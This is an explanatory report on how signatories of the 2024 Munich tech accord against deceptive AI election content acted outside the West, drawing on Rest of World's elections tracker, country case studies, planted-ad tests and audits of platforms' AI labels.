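# Rest of World's 2024 AI elections tracker and how signatories of the Munich tech accord acted outside the West

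## What the companies promised, and which elections the promise covered

Rest of World's 2024 AI Elections Tracker ("the tracker") is a public log of AI-generated content in that year's elections in countries outside North America and Western Europe. Rest of World, a nonprofit news outlet that covers technology beyond the West, launched it on 16 April 2024. Its features director, Victoria Turk, said in *How Rest of World Tracks AI Use in 2024 Elections* (2024), an interview published by the Global Investigative Journalism Network, that the team also planned to note whether platforms removed or labelled such content. Two months before the launch, the owners of the largest platforms had signed a pledge to counter deceptive AI content in elections worldwide, so the tracker can be used to check how they acted in countries that Western newsrooms watch less closely.

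That pledge is the Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections ("the accord"). Company executives announced it on 16 February 2024 at the Munich Security Conference, a yearly meeting of heads of state, military officials and diplomats. They were mainly worried about deepfakes, which are realistic audio, video or images, made or altered with AI, that show a person saying or doing something they did not. The accord is voluntary and short (Munich Security Conference, *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections*, 2024).

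### Who signed

Twenty companies signed on the first day, according to the AI Elections Accord's joint press release, *Technology Industry to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024). Six of them run large platforms for posting and sharing: Meta, Google, TikTok, X, Snap and LinkedIn. Another seven signed chiefly as makers of AI models and tools: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Adobe, Inflection AI, Stability AI (the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion) and ElevenLabs, which clones voices. The rest were Amazon, IBM, Arm, McAfee, Trend Micro, Truepic and Nota. X was the surprise signatory, because its owner, Elon Musk, had sharply cut its content-moderation teams, as O'Brien and Swenson (2024) reported for the Associated Press in *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI*.

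Seven more signatories joined during the year: Gen, GitHub, Intuit, LG AI Research, NetApp, TrueMedia and Zefr. The Munich Security Conference's *MSC Welcomes the "Frontier AI Safety Commitments"* (2024), a statement issued after a summit in Seoul on 21 May, lists the total as 23, and the final list on the conference's website has 27. None of the seven runs a mass social network, so their joining changed little for voters in countries such as Indonesia and South Africa.

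Some widely used services never signed the accord, including the image generator Midjourney and the messaging services Telegram and Signal. WhatsApp belongs to Meta, which did sign, but the platform commitments cover only material "intended for public distribution", which on an ordinary reading excludes private chats. That is a large gap in a country such as India, where parties campaign heavily through WhatsApp groups.

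### What counts as deceptive AI election content

The signatories limited their promise to "Deceptive AI Election Content", a term they defined to cover only audio, video and images. Because the definition excludes text, it does not cover large numbers of machine-written posts or a chatbot's written reply that gives a voter the wrong polling date. The Brennan Center (2024), a law and policy institute at New York University, criticised this omission early on because people had already used chatbots to spread election falsehoods.

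The content must also be "convincing", a word that appears in the accord but not in the press release's summary of it. It must either "deceptively fake or alter the appearance, voice, or actions" of a candidate, an election official or another "key stakeholder" in the election, or give voters false information about when, where and how they can lawfully vote. The accord does not define "key stakeholder". The term probably covers a party leader who is not standing, but it may not cover a film star who appears to endorse a party.

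Whether the promise covers a piece of content therefore depends largely on whether it is deceptive. In their preamble, the companies described the danger as the "intentional and undisclosed" making and spreading of such material, which suggests that a clip openly disclosed as AI is not covered. It is hard to call two videos from early 2024 deceptive in this sense. Before Indonesia's election, a party leader posted a video on X that cloned the face and voice of Suharto, the country's late dictator. The post disclosed the use of AI, though O'Brien and Swenson report that some critics still called it an attempt to intimidate voters. In Pakistan, the party of the imprisoned former prime minister Imran Khan used AI to let him give a video speech to supporters. An altered image that falsely showed the Mexican presidential candidate Xóchitl Gálvez waving the national flag upside down at a rally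 fits the accord's definition much better.

The accord gives satire no blanket exemption and mentions it only in the fourth commitment, where platform operators agreed to pay attention to context and in particular to safeguard "educational, documentary, artistic, satirical, and political expression". Since political expression covers most of what a campaign publishes, a platform that left up a misleading clip from a party's own account could cite this clause.

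Two other limits of the accord matter for the cases in the tracker. It does not cover models meant for research or mainly for business customers. It also includes no specific steps against cheapfakes, which are misleading media made with ordinary editing or false captions, although the signatories acknowledged that these can serve the same purposes as AI-generated fakes.

### The eight commitments

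The text opens with seven broad goals, from prevention to public resilience, then lists eight steps that the companies committed to take "through 2024". People outside the companies can check some of these steps much more fully than others.

| Commitment | What the companies undertook | Can an outsider observe it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technology | Support work on watermarks, signed metadata and detection software; work toward attaching machine-readable marks to realistic AI output | In part: anyone can generate an image and look for the marks |
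| 2. Risk assessment | Assess the AI models in scope for ways people could abuse them | No, unless the company publishes the assessment |
| 3. Detection | Seek to detect deceptive AI election content on their platforms | Only through its results |
| 4. Response | Seek to "appropriately address" the content they detect | Yes: a post is up or gone, with a label or without |
| 5. Cooperation | Share best practices and explore ways to share tools and technical signals | No |
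| 6. Transparency | Tell the public how they address the content, for instance by publishing policies | Yes |
| 7. Outside experts | Keep engaging with civil society groups and academics around the world | In part: those groups can say whether it happened |
| 8. Public awareness | Support education campaigns and tools that give users context | Mostly |

The first commitment is largely about provenance data, the information attached to or hidden in a file that records how it was made. The signatories named two examples: signed metadata from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry standards body, and Google's SynthID watermark. Such marks help only if they are still in the file when it reaches a platform. The Brennan Center warned that a user can strip C2PA's marks from an image in seconds, while Google presents SynthID as harder to remove. The accord also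 covers "open foundational models", which anyone can download. Provenance is even harder to preserve for these models' output, because a company has no way of knowing what people do with a model after releasing it.

The third and fourth commitments matter most for elections abroad, but both are weakly worded, since the companies agreed only to "seek" to detect content and "seek" to address it. In Governing's *Big Tech's New Rules of the Road for AI and Elections* (2024), Rachel Orey of the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, objected that "Seeking is one thing, doing is another" and noted that technology companies had been laying off the staff who do this work. The duty to respond also applies only to content that a company has detected. A platform that detects little in Urdu or isiZulu therefore has little to respond to, and an outsider who finds an unlabelled deepfake cannot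 tell whether the platform missed it or chose to leave it up.

Even so, responses are the best evidence available to outsiders. A reporter can see whether a post carries a label, the platform's notice that AI made or altered it. Researchers can run a planted-ad test, in which they submit rule-breaking ads, see whether the platform approves them, and withdraw them before they run. For model assessments and shared detection signals, the public has to rely on self-reports, the companies' own accounts of what they did.

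### What the accord lacks

The word "remove" does not appear in the accord, although the Brennan Center, in early commentary, described the pledges as including the removal of deceptive content "when needed". The examples under the fourth commitment are instead publishing policies and adding context so that viewers can tell when AI made or altered a clip. A platform that labels a deepfake and leaves it up has therefore kept its promise. In *Tech giants pledge action against deceptive AI in elections*, a report for the US broadcaster NPR, Bond (2024) linked this preference for labels to American politics, where critics on the right had campaigned in Congress and the courts against platforms' handling of election falsehoods. If this is right, a domestic dispute in the United States helped shape what the companies promised voters in other countries.

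The accord also sets no deadlines for responses. One of its seven goals is "swift and proportionate responses", but no commitment gives a number of hours or days, and the only date attached to the eight steps is the end of the year. Another goal is for the companies to jointly evaluate the results of their efforts, but no commitment specifically covers this. The closest is the promise to share best practices.

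The accord sets no measure of success and no penalty for failure. It does not require signatories to report at fixed intervals or give any outside body the right to audit them. The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), which later scored the companies using their own reports, attributed much of the difficulty of judging them to these omissions.

The accord's most important omission for countries outside the West is that it makes no commitments by country or language, so a company could concentrate its effort on the United States and Europe without breaching it. The accord mentions languages once, to say that AI can help moderation teams work consistently across many of them. *Big Tech's Voluntary Accord* (2024), a statement by the American media-advocacy group Free Press, points out that the companies had not agreed to hire the people needed to do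 this. The Brennan Center wanted monthly reports giving the number of moderators and investigators at each company and how many were fluent in the languages of the countries voting that year. Campaigners elsewhere had already called for country-specific election plans. Mona Shtaya of Digital Action, which convenes the Global Coalition for Tech Justice, told TIME that the platforms had largely ignored these calls, and that what they did publish seldom gave moderator numbers by country, language or dialect.

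### First reactions

Politicians at the launch praised the accord. The Munich Security Conference (2024) quoted the Greek prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, calling it "a clear step in the right direction", while Věra Jourová of the European Commission welcomed the voluntary action and added that the Commission would insist on full compliance with the law. Two months before India's general election, Business Standard's editorial *Munich AI accord* (2024) called the pledge timely.

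Advocacy groups were less enthusiastic, mostly because they considered the promises vague and old. Public Citizen's *Tech Accord Will Help Protect Elections from AI* (2024) welcomed the voluntary steps but concluded that "it's not enough". Free Press pointed out that between November 2022 and November 2023, Meta, Twitter (now X) and YouTube had dropped 17 policies protecting users and elections and laid off more than 40,000 employees in total. Bond found that the agreement largely described work the companies were already doing. Meta, TikTok and Google, for example, already required users to disclose realistic AI content.

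Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, defended the accord's loose terms. He told the Associated Press that each company "quite rightly has its own set of content policies" and that the accord was not an attempt to put everyone in a "straitjacket". Bruegel, a Brussels economics think tank, also defended the accord in *Tech firms' promise to fight election fakes is a good start* (2024). It granted that the criticisms were valid but thought them beside the point, because nobody had a complete solution to election fakes and even a perfect one would have come too late for that year's votes. This is a fair answer to those who wanted binding global rules by the summer, but it does not explain why the companies could not have agreed to count and publish what they did, which requires no new technology.

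### Which elections came after the promise

The companies signed in the middle of February, when part of the election year was already over.

| Country | National vote in 2024 | Relative to the signing on 16 February |
|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 7 January | 40 days before |
| Pakistan | 8 February | 8 days before |
| Indonesia | 14 February | 2 days before |
| India | 19 April to 1 June | began 63 days after |
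| South Africa | 29 May | 103 days after |
| Mexico | 2 June | 107 days after |

The date for Bangladesh comes from *Bangladesh*, a country study by International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that supports democracy. The dates for India come from *We, the people echo in unison and keep the wheels of democracy* (2024), an Election Commission of India press note from the last day of polling.

The order matters because the tracker goes back to the start of January, and when it went live most of its entries concerned Indonesia, Pakistan and Bangladesh. A deepfake that circulated in Dhaka in the first week of January predates the accord, so it can show that a platform failed to apply its own rules at the time, but not that it broke the pledge. The exception is content that stayed up or spread again after 16 February. The third and fourth commitments apply to whatever a platform hosts, regardless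 of when someone posted it, so a fake from the Indonesian campaign that was still online and unlabelled in March is relevant to the accord, although it could no longer affect that vote.

India, South Africa and Mexico are the proper tests of the accord, although it set no date by which companies had to have their labelling and detection tools in use. O'Brien and Swenson noted on the day of the signing that most of the tools the companies had announced were not yet in use. A company could have introduced its first AI labels in July, after all three countries had finished voting, and still have met the wording of its commitment.

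## What the tracker recorded, country by country

Each entry in the tracker began as a short piece of reporting. Rest of World asked contributors in countries with elections to look for AI content and pitch what they found. They then tried to find out who had made it, why, with which tools and how it was spreading. Other organisations passed on examples, and readers could submit posts. Turk told the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, that a few readers did so on the first day (the investigative journalists' network GIJN reprinted the interview). Readers probably sent few posts after that. *Adaptation and Innovation* (Linzer, Zommer and Vesteinsson, 2025), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital rights group, compared eight trackers of AI incidents and found that those inviting public submissions received very few, and some received none.

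Confirming that a post used AI was often harder than finding it. According to Turk, many creators openly said they had used AI, and some were showing off. For the other posts, staff ran the files through detection tools, which score the likelihood that AI made them. Turk considered none of these tools foolproof, so the team also consulted researchers and local fact-checkers, looked for lip movements that did not match the sound, and checked whether the people shown had been in that place at that time.

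Editors then published a summary with the political context and a link to the original post, and users could filter entries by month, country and platform. The team also wanted to keep copies because platforms or posters might take the originals down. Turk said the team was "trying to include" platform responses, meaning labels and removals, so some entries might not have them.

From the start, the tracker was meant to cover only "the most noteworthy incidents" of AI-generated election content, according to its introduction, as quoted in beSpacific's *2024 Election Trackers* (2024). Contributors could propose any type of content, made by anyone and with any intent, and Turk said the team took no view on whether a use was good or bad. Many entries therefore do not involve deception.

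### Pakistan and Belarus

Turk cited two entries as examples of AI helping politicians reach voters. The first was Imran Khan's speech from prison. His party, Pakistan Tehreek-e-Insaf (PTI), used an AI version of his voice at least twice, both times before the accord was signed.

According to The Nation's *In the "Year of Elections," Is AI on the Ballot?*, the first speech closed a rally on 17 December 2023 that PTI held online because the authorities had restricted its public gatherings. Khan sent a script in shorthand from his cell. The party rewrote it in his usual rhetorical style and produced four minutes of speech with a voice clone from ElevenLabs, which signed the accord two months later. The Decoder's *AI steps in as Imran Khan's voice for a virtual rally* put the audience on Facebook and YouTube at more than 4.5 million. Newsday put it at more than a million and reported that PTI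 confirmed the use of AI.

The second was a victory speech after the vote of 8 February 2024. Sloan (2024) described the speech in the Fortune article *Things are absolutely bonkers in Pakistan right now*. It appeared on Khan's own YouTube channel, where Global Voices (2024) took a screenshot of it. Turk did not say which speech the entry concerned, but it was probably the victory speech, because the tracker's record starts in January 2024.

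The second example came from Belarus, where the opposition created an AI candidate that used ChatGPT to answer voters' questions. A real opposition candidate could have been in danger for doing the same. Turk gave no date or audience figure. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, signed the accord, but the accord doesn't cover written answers, and voters were unlikely to mistake an openly artificial candidate for a real person.

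### Indonesia, India and South Africa

Turk did not describe the tracker's Indonesian entries in the interview. The incidents below come from other outlets and research groups, and Rest of World may not have logged all of them.

The best-known Indonesian case is an AI-generated video of the late dictator Suharto. Erwin Aksa, deputy chairman of the Golkar party, posted it on Instagram and X on 6 January 2024. BenarNews' *Fake Suharto video fuels debate on AI use in Indonesian election campaign* quotes the cloned Suharto inviting viewers to elect Golkar's candidates. Aksa told CNN's Chen that the party wanted to remind people how much their votes mattered. By the time of Chen's report, the video had more than 4.7 million views on X and had spread to TikTok, Facebook and YouTube. The companies that own these platforms all signed the accord about six weeks after Aksa's post.

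Other uses of AI in Indonesia were more routine. The election's winner, Prabowo Subianto, appeared in campaign videos as an AI-generated image, according to Reuters Institute's *Indonesia* (2024). Linzer and colleagues report that some candidates paid for a service that used ChatGPT to write speeches and plan strategy.

In India, much of the AI content came from the parties themselves. New Lines Magazine's *AI and Deepfakes Played a Big Role in India's Elections* (2024) cites an estimate that they spent $50 million on authorised AI material. In February the opposition Congress party posted a parody on Instagram that put Prime Minister Narendra Modi's face and cloned voice into a pop song called "Thief", mocking his closeness to the industrialist Gautam Adani. Modi's party, the BJP, responded with a face-swapped video of the Congress leader Rahul Gandhi. In Tamil Nadu, the regional party DMK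 used AI to recreate its former leader Muthuvel Karunanidhi, who died in 2018. The Nation Thailand's *Deepfake videos and images grow ahead of Indian polls, stirring unease* (2024) describes the AI Karunanidhi scolding the national government at a party conference on 21 January, before an audience that knew he was dead.

Some Indian deepfakes were meant to mislead. One altered a video of the Bollywood actor Ranveer Singh praising Modi so that Singh appeared to criticise the prime minister. Another showed the actor Aamir Khan mocking the BJP, and in other faked clips television anchors predicted election wins. Pasricha (2024) reported for Voice of America, in *AI, deepfakes, social media influencers*, that deepfakes of film stars criticising Modi went viral and were apparently taken down later. It is unclear whether the platforms or the people who posted them removed them.

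Many politicians asked for more harmful content. Divyendra Singh Jadoun, who makes AI content for Indian campaigns, told New Lines Magazine that he had refused 50 to 70 unsavoury requests since the previous year. One client had a genuine but damaging video of a candidate and wanted Jadoun to turn it into a convincing deepfake, so that the client could dismiss the real footage as fake. Tech Policy Press reported that politicians also asked an AI expert to fake audio of opponents making gaffes and to put faces on explicit images.

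In India, the fact-checking site BOOM published 258 fact-checks from March to the end of May, and 12 of them, just under 5 percent, concerned AI-generated images or video. This share covers only what one newsroom chose to check, so it does not measure how much AI content was circulating, but it suggests that most election misinformation did not involve AI. The BJP accused Congress of deepfaking a video in which Home Minister Amit Shah seemed to promise an end to caste quotas. The clip turned out to be a cheapfake, made with ordinary editing, so the accord's commitments did not cover it.

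The clearest South African case came after the signing. Van Damme recounts in *Disinformation, governance and the South African election* that on 9 March 2024 Duduzile Zuma-Sambudla, a daughter of former president Jacob Zuma, shared a deepfake video on X in which Donald Trump urged South Africans to vote for uMkhonto weSizwe (MK), her father's new party. According to a study cited by the German broadcaster DW, it was the most shared AI content of the election. In a second deepfake, Joe Biden threatened South Africa with sanctions if the governing African National Congress won.

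X was therefore hosting a popular political deepfake three weeks after its owner signed the accord, but the definition may not cover the clip. Trump was not a candidate or an election official in South Africa, so the definition would apply only if X treated him, a foreign politician, as a "key stakeholder" in the vote. *Lessons learned from South Africa's 2024 elections* (2024), from DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, found that X struggled with election falsehoods. Its Community Notes, which are corrections written by users, sometimes misled people or appeared only after a false post had spread.

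An earlier South African fake shows a problem with the word "convincing" in the accord's definition. An imitation of President Cyril Ramaphosa announcing a controversial plan for the country's energy crisis began circulating in August 2023. An analysis in Polity (2024) found it unconvincing but inflammatory enough to spread widely. Because the definition requires a fake to be convincing, the accord would not have covered such a clip even if it had appeared after the signing.

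### Testing the Gálvez image against the accord

The tracker entry most useful for checking whether signatories kept to the accord is an altered image of the Mexican opposition candidate Xóchitl Gálvez with an upside-down flag, posted by an account on X. GIJN does not identify who ran the account or give a motive, but the image obviously made Gálvez look careless or disrespectful towards a national symbol. Whether it is evidence of a kept or broken promise depends on four questions.

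The account probably posted it after the signing. GIJN's caption calls the entry recent, and Turk spoke between the tracker's launch on 16 April and the Mexican vote on 2 June, but a recent entry can describe an older post. The exact date matters little because the accord also applies to older posts that are still online.

X, which signed the accord, hosted the image, but whoever made it could have used a tool from a company that never signed.

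The image very likely meets the definition. It is a picture that alters a candidate's actions, and viewers had little reason to doubt it because an upside-down flag is a mistake a real politician could make. The doubt is whether AI was used to make it. Researchers at Purdue University, who run a database of political deepfakes, told Linzer and colleagues that they had trouble telling AI images from photoshopped ones. If someone had altered the picture with ordinary editing software, it would be a cheapfake, but Rest of World's checks make that unlikely.

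GIJN's account mentions no label or removal by X and doesn't say how many people saw the image. Without that information, the case cannot show whether X kept its promise. Settling the question would require dated captures of the post over several days and some indication of when X became aware of it.

The accord did not require YouTube to act against Khan's speech. Both versions came out before the signing, and the speech was not deceptive, since Khan wrote the December script and the party confirmed that the voice was artificial. Signatories were involved, because Google owns YouTube and the December voice came from ElevenLabs, but leaving the speech up is not evidence of whether Google kept its commitments. Counting both tracker entries as "AI content left online" would group a probable failure with a legitimate campaign speech.

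Mexico also had deceptive content that drew less notice abroad. Linzer and colleagues found that AI images and audio affected candidates mainly in local races, and that AI played a smaller part in the campaign than many had predicted. In *Artificial Intelligence and Information Integrity*, Becker Castellaro, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) likewise describe the uses in Mexico and Brazil as isolated and limited. They were most concerned about demeaning and sexual deepfakes, which disproportionately targeted women and LGBTQIA+ candidates. Public trackers probably underrepresent this material. Rest of World reserved the right to withhold content that could do particular damage, and the German Marshall Fund, an American foundation with its own tracker, avoided citing sources that would lead readers to explicit images.

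### What Rest of World concluded

In December 2024 Michael Zelenko of Rest of World told Linzer and colleagues that the team had rarely found material "actually intended to deceive". Zelenko thought AI had made misinformation cheaper to produce without giving it the destructive effect many people had feared.

The tracker's method may have exaggerated how rare deception was. A contributor can quickly confirm AI use when a party advertises it, but people who want to deceive hide it, and the best fakes may never reach a fact-checker. But projects that used other methods reached similar results. The Purdue team found more satire than it expected. Researchers at New York University, who collected AI material from American political campaigns, noticed that the press had already covered most of the harmful examples, while their own searches mainly turned up harmless ones. The finding that deception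 was rare therefore looks fairly solid for public posts, but it doesn't cover private WhatsApp groups, which none of these teams could search.

Zelenko also concluded that, although no single piece of content had been decisive, AI had made the information space "louder and noisier and trashier" and had damaged people's faith in what they see. This is an editor's judgement after a year of looking at such material. A log of incidents cannot measure trust, which would take repeated surveys of voters. Christina Walker of the Purdue team explained that the harm is hard to record because a deepfake, unlike a crashing self-driving car, seldom does its damage in one instant.

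If Zelenko is right, the accord addressed the smaller part of the problem. The companies promised to deal with individual deceptive items, but the noise came largely from memes, satire and campaign material that the accord's definition leaves out. Voters might still have trusted less of what they saw even if every signatory had fully kept its promises.

However, Adrienne Goldstein, who worked on the German Marshall Fund's tracker, saw specific cases outside the United States where AI content had a clear impact.

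### How other counts compare

Several groups counted AI incidents in the same period, and their totals differ enormously.

| Who counted | What they counted | Total |
|---|---|---|
| German Marshall Fund | Notable deepfakes and other uses of generative AI around elections worldwide | Fewer than 200 |
| International Panel on the Information Environment | Deceptive election deepfakes in 50 countries | 215 |
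| Purdue University | Political deepfakes and cheapfakes, plus real material that users called fake | More than 700 |
| Abundance Institute | News articles about AI in the US election | More than 46,500 |

CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* gives the second figure, citing the panel, an international scientific body. Linzer and colleagues gathered the others by early 2025.

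The counts differ mostly because each group defined a single case differently. The Abundance Institute, an American think tank, collected articles automatically, so one deepfake could produce hundreds of entries. The German Marshall Fund's *Spitting Images* covers only "significant" cases, which its staff confirmed mainly through news coverage, academic work and fact-checkers. Rest of World could publish incidents that nobody had reported before because finding them was part of its contributors' job.

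The panel's count matches the accord's subject most closely because it covers deceptive deepfakes in national elections. It averages about four per country. BOOM alone published 12 checks of AI images and video in India in about three months. The panel's count therefore probably includes only the more prominent cases, though India is also far larger than most of the 50 countries. DGAP's *AI/Democracy Initiative*, a project of the German Council on Foreign Relations that also works from media reports, concedes that it misses cases but argues that the reported ones are the most influential. This is plausible for presidential candidates, but less so for a local candidate in rural Mexico whom the national press does not follow.

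### Why the entries cannot yield an enforcement rate

Researchers outside the companies cannot use the tracker to calculate a platform's enforcement rate, the share of all rule-breaking posts it labels or removes, because they do not know how many such posts existed. Dividing the platform's responses by the number of tracker entries does not solve this, because how a post reaches the tracker depends partly on what the platform has already done.

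The log can understate or overstate how often a platform removes deceptive clips. If users post 100 clips, the platform removes 80 within an hour, and contributors find ten of the 20 still online, the log would show a removal rate of zero when the true rate is 80 percent. If the platform instead ignores all 100 until journalists ask about ten, and then removes those ten, the log would show a rate of 100 percent when the true rate is 10 percent. A missing post is ambiguous too, since its author may have deleted it.

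The companies also made counting harder for outside researchers. Twitter, now X, ended researchers' free access to its data feed in 2023, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for following how posts spread on its platforms. In 2020, DFRLab had used data from Facebook, Reddit and Twitter to score the reach of foreign interference claims, but it had to drop that measure for 2024. Zeve Sanderson, who directs the New York University centre behind one of the databases, wished researchers did not have to build such databases, because the platforms already hold the data.

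A tracker entry with a full history could show that a signatory had left a deceptive fake unlabelled, and one such case would disprove a claim that a platform's system never fails. To estimate how often it fails, researchers need a set of posts whose total number they know in advance, such as the ads in a planted-ad test.

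## What outside tests found about enforcement

Campaign groups tested ad enforcement twice around India's 2024 election, submitting their own ads to YouTube in the weeks before voting began and to Facebook during voting.

### Planted ads in India

For *Votes will not be counted* (2024), the campaign groups Access Now and Global Witness wrote 16 short pieces of false election information and translated them from English into Hindi and Telugu. They included claims that women could vote by text message and that the voting age had risen from 18 to 21. The groups turned the texts into 48 short videos and submitted them to YouTube as ads in February and March. YouTube approved all 48, although its published rules list false claims about voting by text and invented age limits as examples of banned content. The groups withdrew the ads before anyone saw them.

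Google replied that none of the ads had run and that an ad which passes "an initial technical check" can still be blocked later. It said the researchers had deleted the ads before the remaining reviews could take place. The groups answered that advertisers can publish within hours during a campaign, so voters will already have seen an ad that is removed later. The test shows what got past YouTube's first check, but only Google knows how much its later checks catch.

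The videos showed black text on a coloured background and contained no AI-generated material, so the accord did not apply to them, even though false voting instructions are one of the two kinds of content it covers. YouTube failed to enforce its own rules, but this did not break the pledge.

The corporate accountability group Ekō and India Civil Watch International tested Facebook with 22 ads in English, Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati and Kannada, each with an AI-generated image made in Stable Diffusion, Midjourney or DALL-E. They scheduled the ads for the "silence period" that starts 48 hours before polling, when Indian rules forbid election advertising. Meta approved 14 of the 22 within 24 hours, according to Ekō's *As India election underway* (2024). Some called for the burning of Muslims, and one for the execution of a prominent lawmaker.

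Meta rejected only five of the 22 ads for their content, citing hate speech or incitement. It rejected three more because the accounts were not authorised to run political ads. The researchers also got a variant of one violent ad approved by changing a few words or generating a new image.

In its written reply, Meta asked for details of the offending content, cited its rule that advertisers must disclose realistic AI material in political ads, and pointed out that it had signed the accord. A spokesperson told Storyboard18, an Indian trade publication, that the company could not comment on the claims because the researchers had deleted the ads immediately.

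Most of these ads probably fell outside the accord too. The images Ekō describes, which include a person burning a voting machine, migrants crowding a border crossing and places of worship on fire, are inflammatory, but they do not fake a candidate's words or actions or misinform people about how to vote. The test is better evidence about detection. Meta's ad review did not flag images from three of the best-known generators as AI-made, and fellow signatories of the accord had built two of those generators. Since the ads never ran, nobody can say whether a label would have appeared later.

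Both tests measure only ad review. Platforms check ads before publication, but ordinary posts usually go up at once, and platforms have to find false ones afterwards through software or user reports. Ad review should be the easier job. Even so, the share of planted ads a platform approves doesn't show how many false posts it removes.

### South Africa and Mexico

The best-documented tests in South Africa predate the accord. In June 2023, Global Witness (2023) and the Legal Resources Centre, a South African public interest law firm, submitted ten xenophobic ads in English and Afrikaans, and nine of them in Xhosa and Zulu as well. Some called on the police to kill foreigners. Facebook, TikTok and YouTube approved every one. That December, the two groups submitted ten ads abusing women journalists to the same platforms and X, again in four languages. Global Witness reported that all four companies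 had approved ads from the set.

There is less evidence on the 2024 campaign itself. Jean-Andre Deenik reports that in the Legal Resources Centre's later tests, TikTok and YouTube accepted ads with false voting information, including the wrong election date. Deenik gives no number of ads, approval rates or company replies, and does not mention AI content. The other results Deenik reports, on xenophobic ads and the harassment of women journalists, are so similar to those from 2023 that some may come from the same tests.

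For Mexico, nobody appears to have published a planted-ad test.

### Audits of AI labels

Researchers test labelling by posting their own AI images and videos and checking whether a label appears. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, released the first large audit of this kind in October 2025. Over three weeks it made 516 posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33 percent. Pinterest did best, at 55 percent. Google and Meta regularly failed to label images from their own AI tools, and TikTok labelled only the videos made with its in-app tool. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings and described labelling as a work in progress.

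Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved. Six months later, for *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) used ten AI tools to make 17 files of a person walking down a street. They uploaded the files to four platforms, which labelled 36 of the 59 uploads.

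| Platform | Labelled in Indicator's audit, March 2026 | Labelled by Rijsbosch and colleagues' count, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| YouTube | About 50% | 63% (5 of 8) |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | 82% (14 of 17) |
| X | Not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |

Instagram's jump is hard to interpret because the second audit was small and used a different mix of tools, though the general direction is still upwards. None of these audits took place in 2024, and the accord's commitments had expired before the first one. But if the platforms missed two thirds of plain test posts in late 2025, they are unlikely to have had reliable automatic labels during the Indian, South African and Mexican campaigns.

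Platforms can also label test uploads more easily than real posts, because researchers leave the provenance data in place. Rijsbosch and colleagues therefore examined 500 posts that the four platforms had recommended in August 2026. Among the posts they found through keywords such as "war", "flood" and "trump", they identified 43 deepfakes, only 14 of which carried a platform label. The median deepfake in the full sample had 160,000 views. Their definition of a deepfake is broader than the accord's because it includes realistic scenes without politicians.

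### How a label fails

For an automatic label to appear, the AI tool usually has to write provenance data into the file, the data has to survive until the file reaches the platform, and the platform has to read it and show users a notice. The audits found failures at each step.

Some AI tools do too little to mark their output. In September 2026, files from the video generator Luma carried a visible watermark, but the researchers found no machine-readable mark. Laws in California and the European Union had begun on 2 August to require AI companies to make their output detectable, yet when Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS checked 13 providers that month, seven seemed to have no public detection tool.

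Platforms often remove the data that a tool does add. Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their own posts and found that the platforms had stripped most of the original marks, although Google's and OpenAI's detectors could still recognise some files. According to the copy of its report in the AI Incident Database, The Washington Post ran a test with a fake video and found that no platform it tested kept the Content Credentials, the signed metadata that the accord had named as an example. Copies saved from those platforms and reposted elsewhere therefore lack that metadata.

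Platforms also look for different marks. The IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, said that in March 2026 Instagram seemed to read the simple metadata tag that Meta's generator writes, but not the C2PA metadata that Google and OpenAI use. LinkedIn did the reverse. Pinterest looked for both but could not interpret Google's more complex version. A correctly marked image could therefore get no label because its maker and the platform had adopted different parts of the same industry's standards.

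Finally, Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helps lead the C2PA effort, told Indicator that many platforms use the data internally without displaying it. YouTube and Instagram put some labels only in a post's description, which users must click to open. In Bangladesh, fact-checkers found that Facebook's label appeared in the main app but not in the web version or in Facebook Lite, a slimmed-down version of the app.

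### The Kurdish audio clip

Outsiders rarely learn why a deepfake has no label, but they did in one case from October 2024 because the Oversight Board questioned Meta about what it had done. The Board hears appeals against Meta's decisions and can overrule the company on individual posts.

Less than two weeks before Iraqi Kurdistan's parliamentary election, a media outlet tied to the Kurdistan Democratic Party posted a two-minute recording on Facebook in which two politicians from a rival party, the brothers Bafel and Qubad Talabani, supposedly discussed rigging the vote. The outlet had about four million followers, and the post drew about 200,000 views. According to the Oversight Board's *Alleged Audio Call to Rig Elections in Iraqi Kurdistan*, two users reported the post, and Meta closed both reports without human review. Meta's system for spotting posts likely to go viral also flagged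 it but ranked it too low to reach a reviewer.

Meanwhile, Meta's election team had found three other posts with the same audio, which together had more than 1.5 million views. Meta asked a news outlet and a partner organisation to assess the recording, and they pointed to stilted conversation, disjointed background sound and the results of detection tools. Meta then labelled the three posts as possibly "digitally created or altered", but not the reported one. It told the Board that if it labelled every copy, it might also label posts that debunked the audio.

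The Board rejected that explanation in June 2025 and ordered Meta to label the post. It also learned that Meta could automatically detect AI marks only in still images, so the company relied on users to disclose AI in video and audio. Meta had no Kurdish-language fact-checkers for the election. Its warning labels were not available in Sorani Kurdish, although users could set Facebook to that language.

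This case comes closer than any other in this section to a broken promise under the accord. The vote was in 2024, Meta had signed, and the clip apparently faked the voices of leading politicians to mislead voters. Meta also knew about the recording and had judged it deceptive enough to label elsewhere. The main doubt is whether AI made it, since Meta's label doesn't specify the method. Meta could also answer that it had promised only to "seek" to address such content and that it had labelled the copies with the most views.

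In its August response to the ruling, Meta (2025) wrote that its staff would now consider labeling identical copies, except where a user is condemning or debunking the clip. It added that its labels were available in more than 70 languages but not in every language its apps support, and it gave no date for adding the rest.

### Elections in 2025 and 2026

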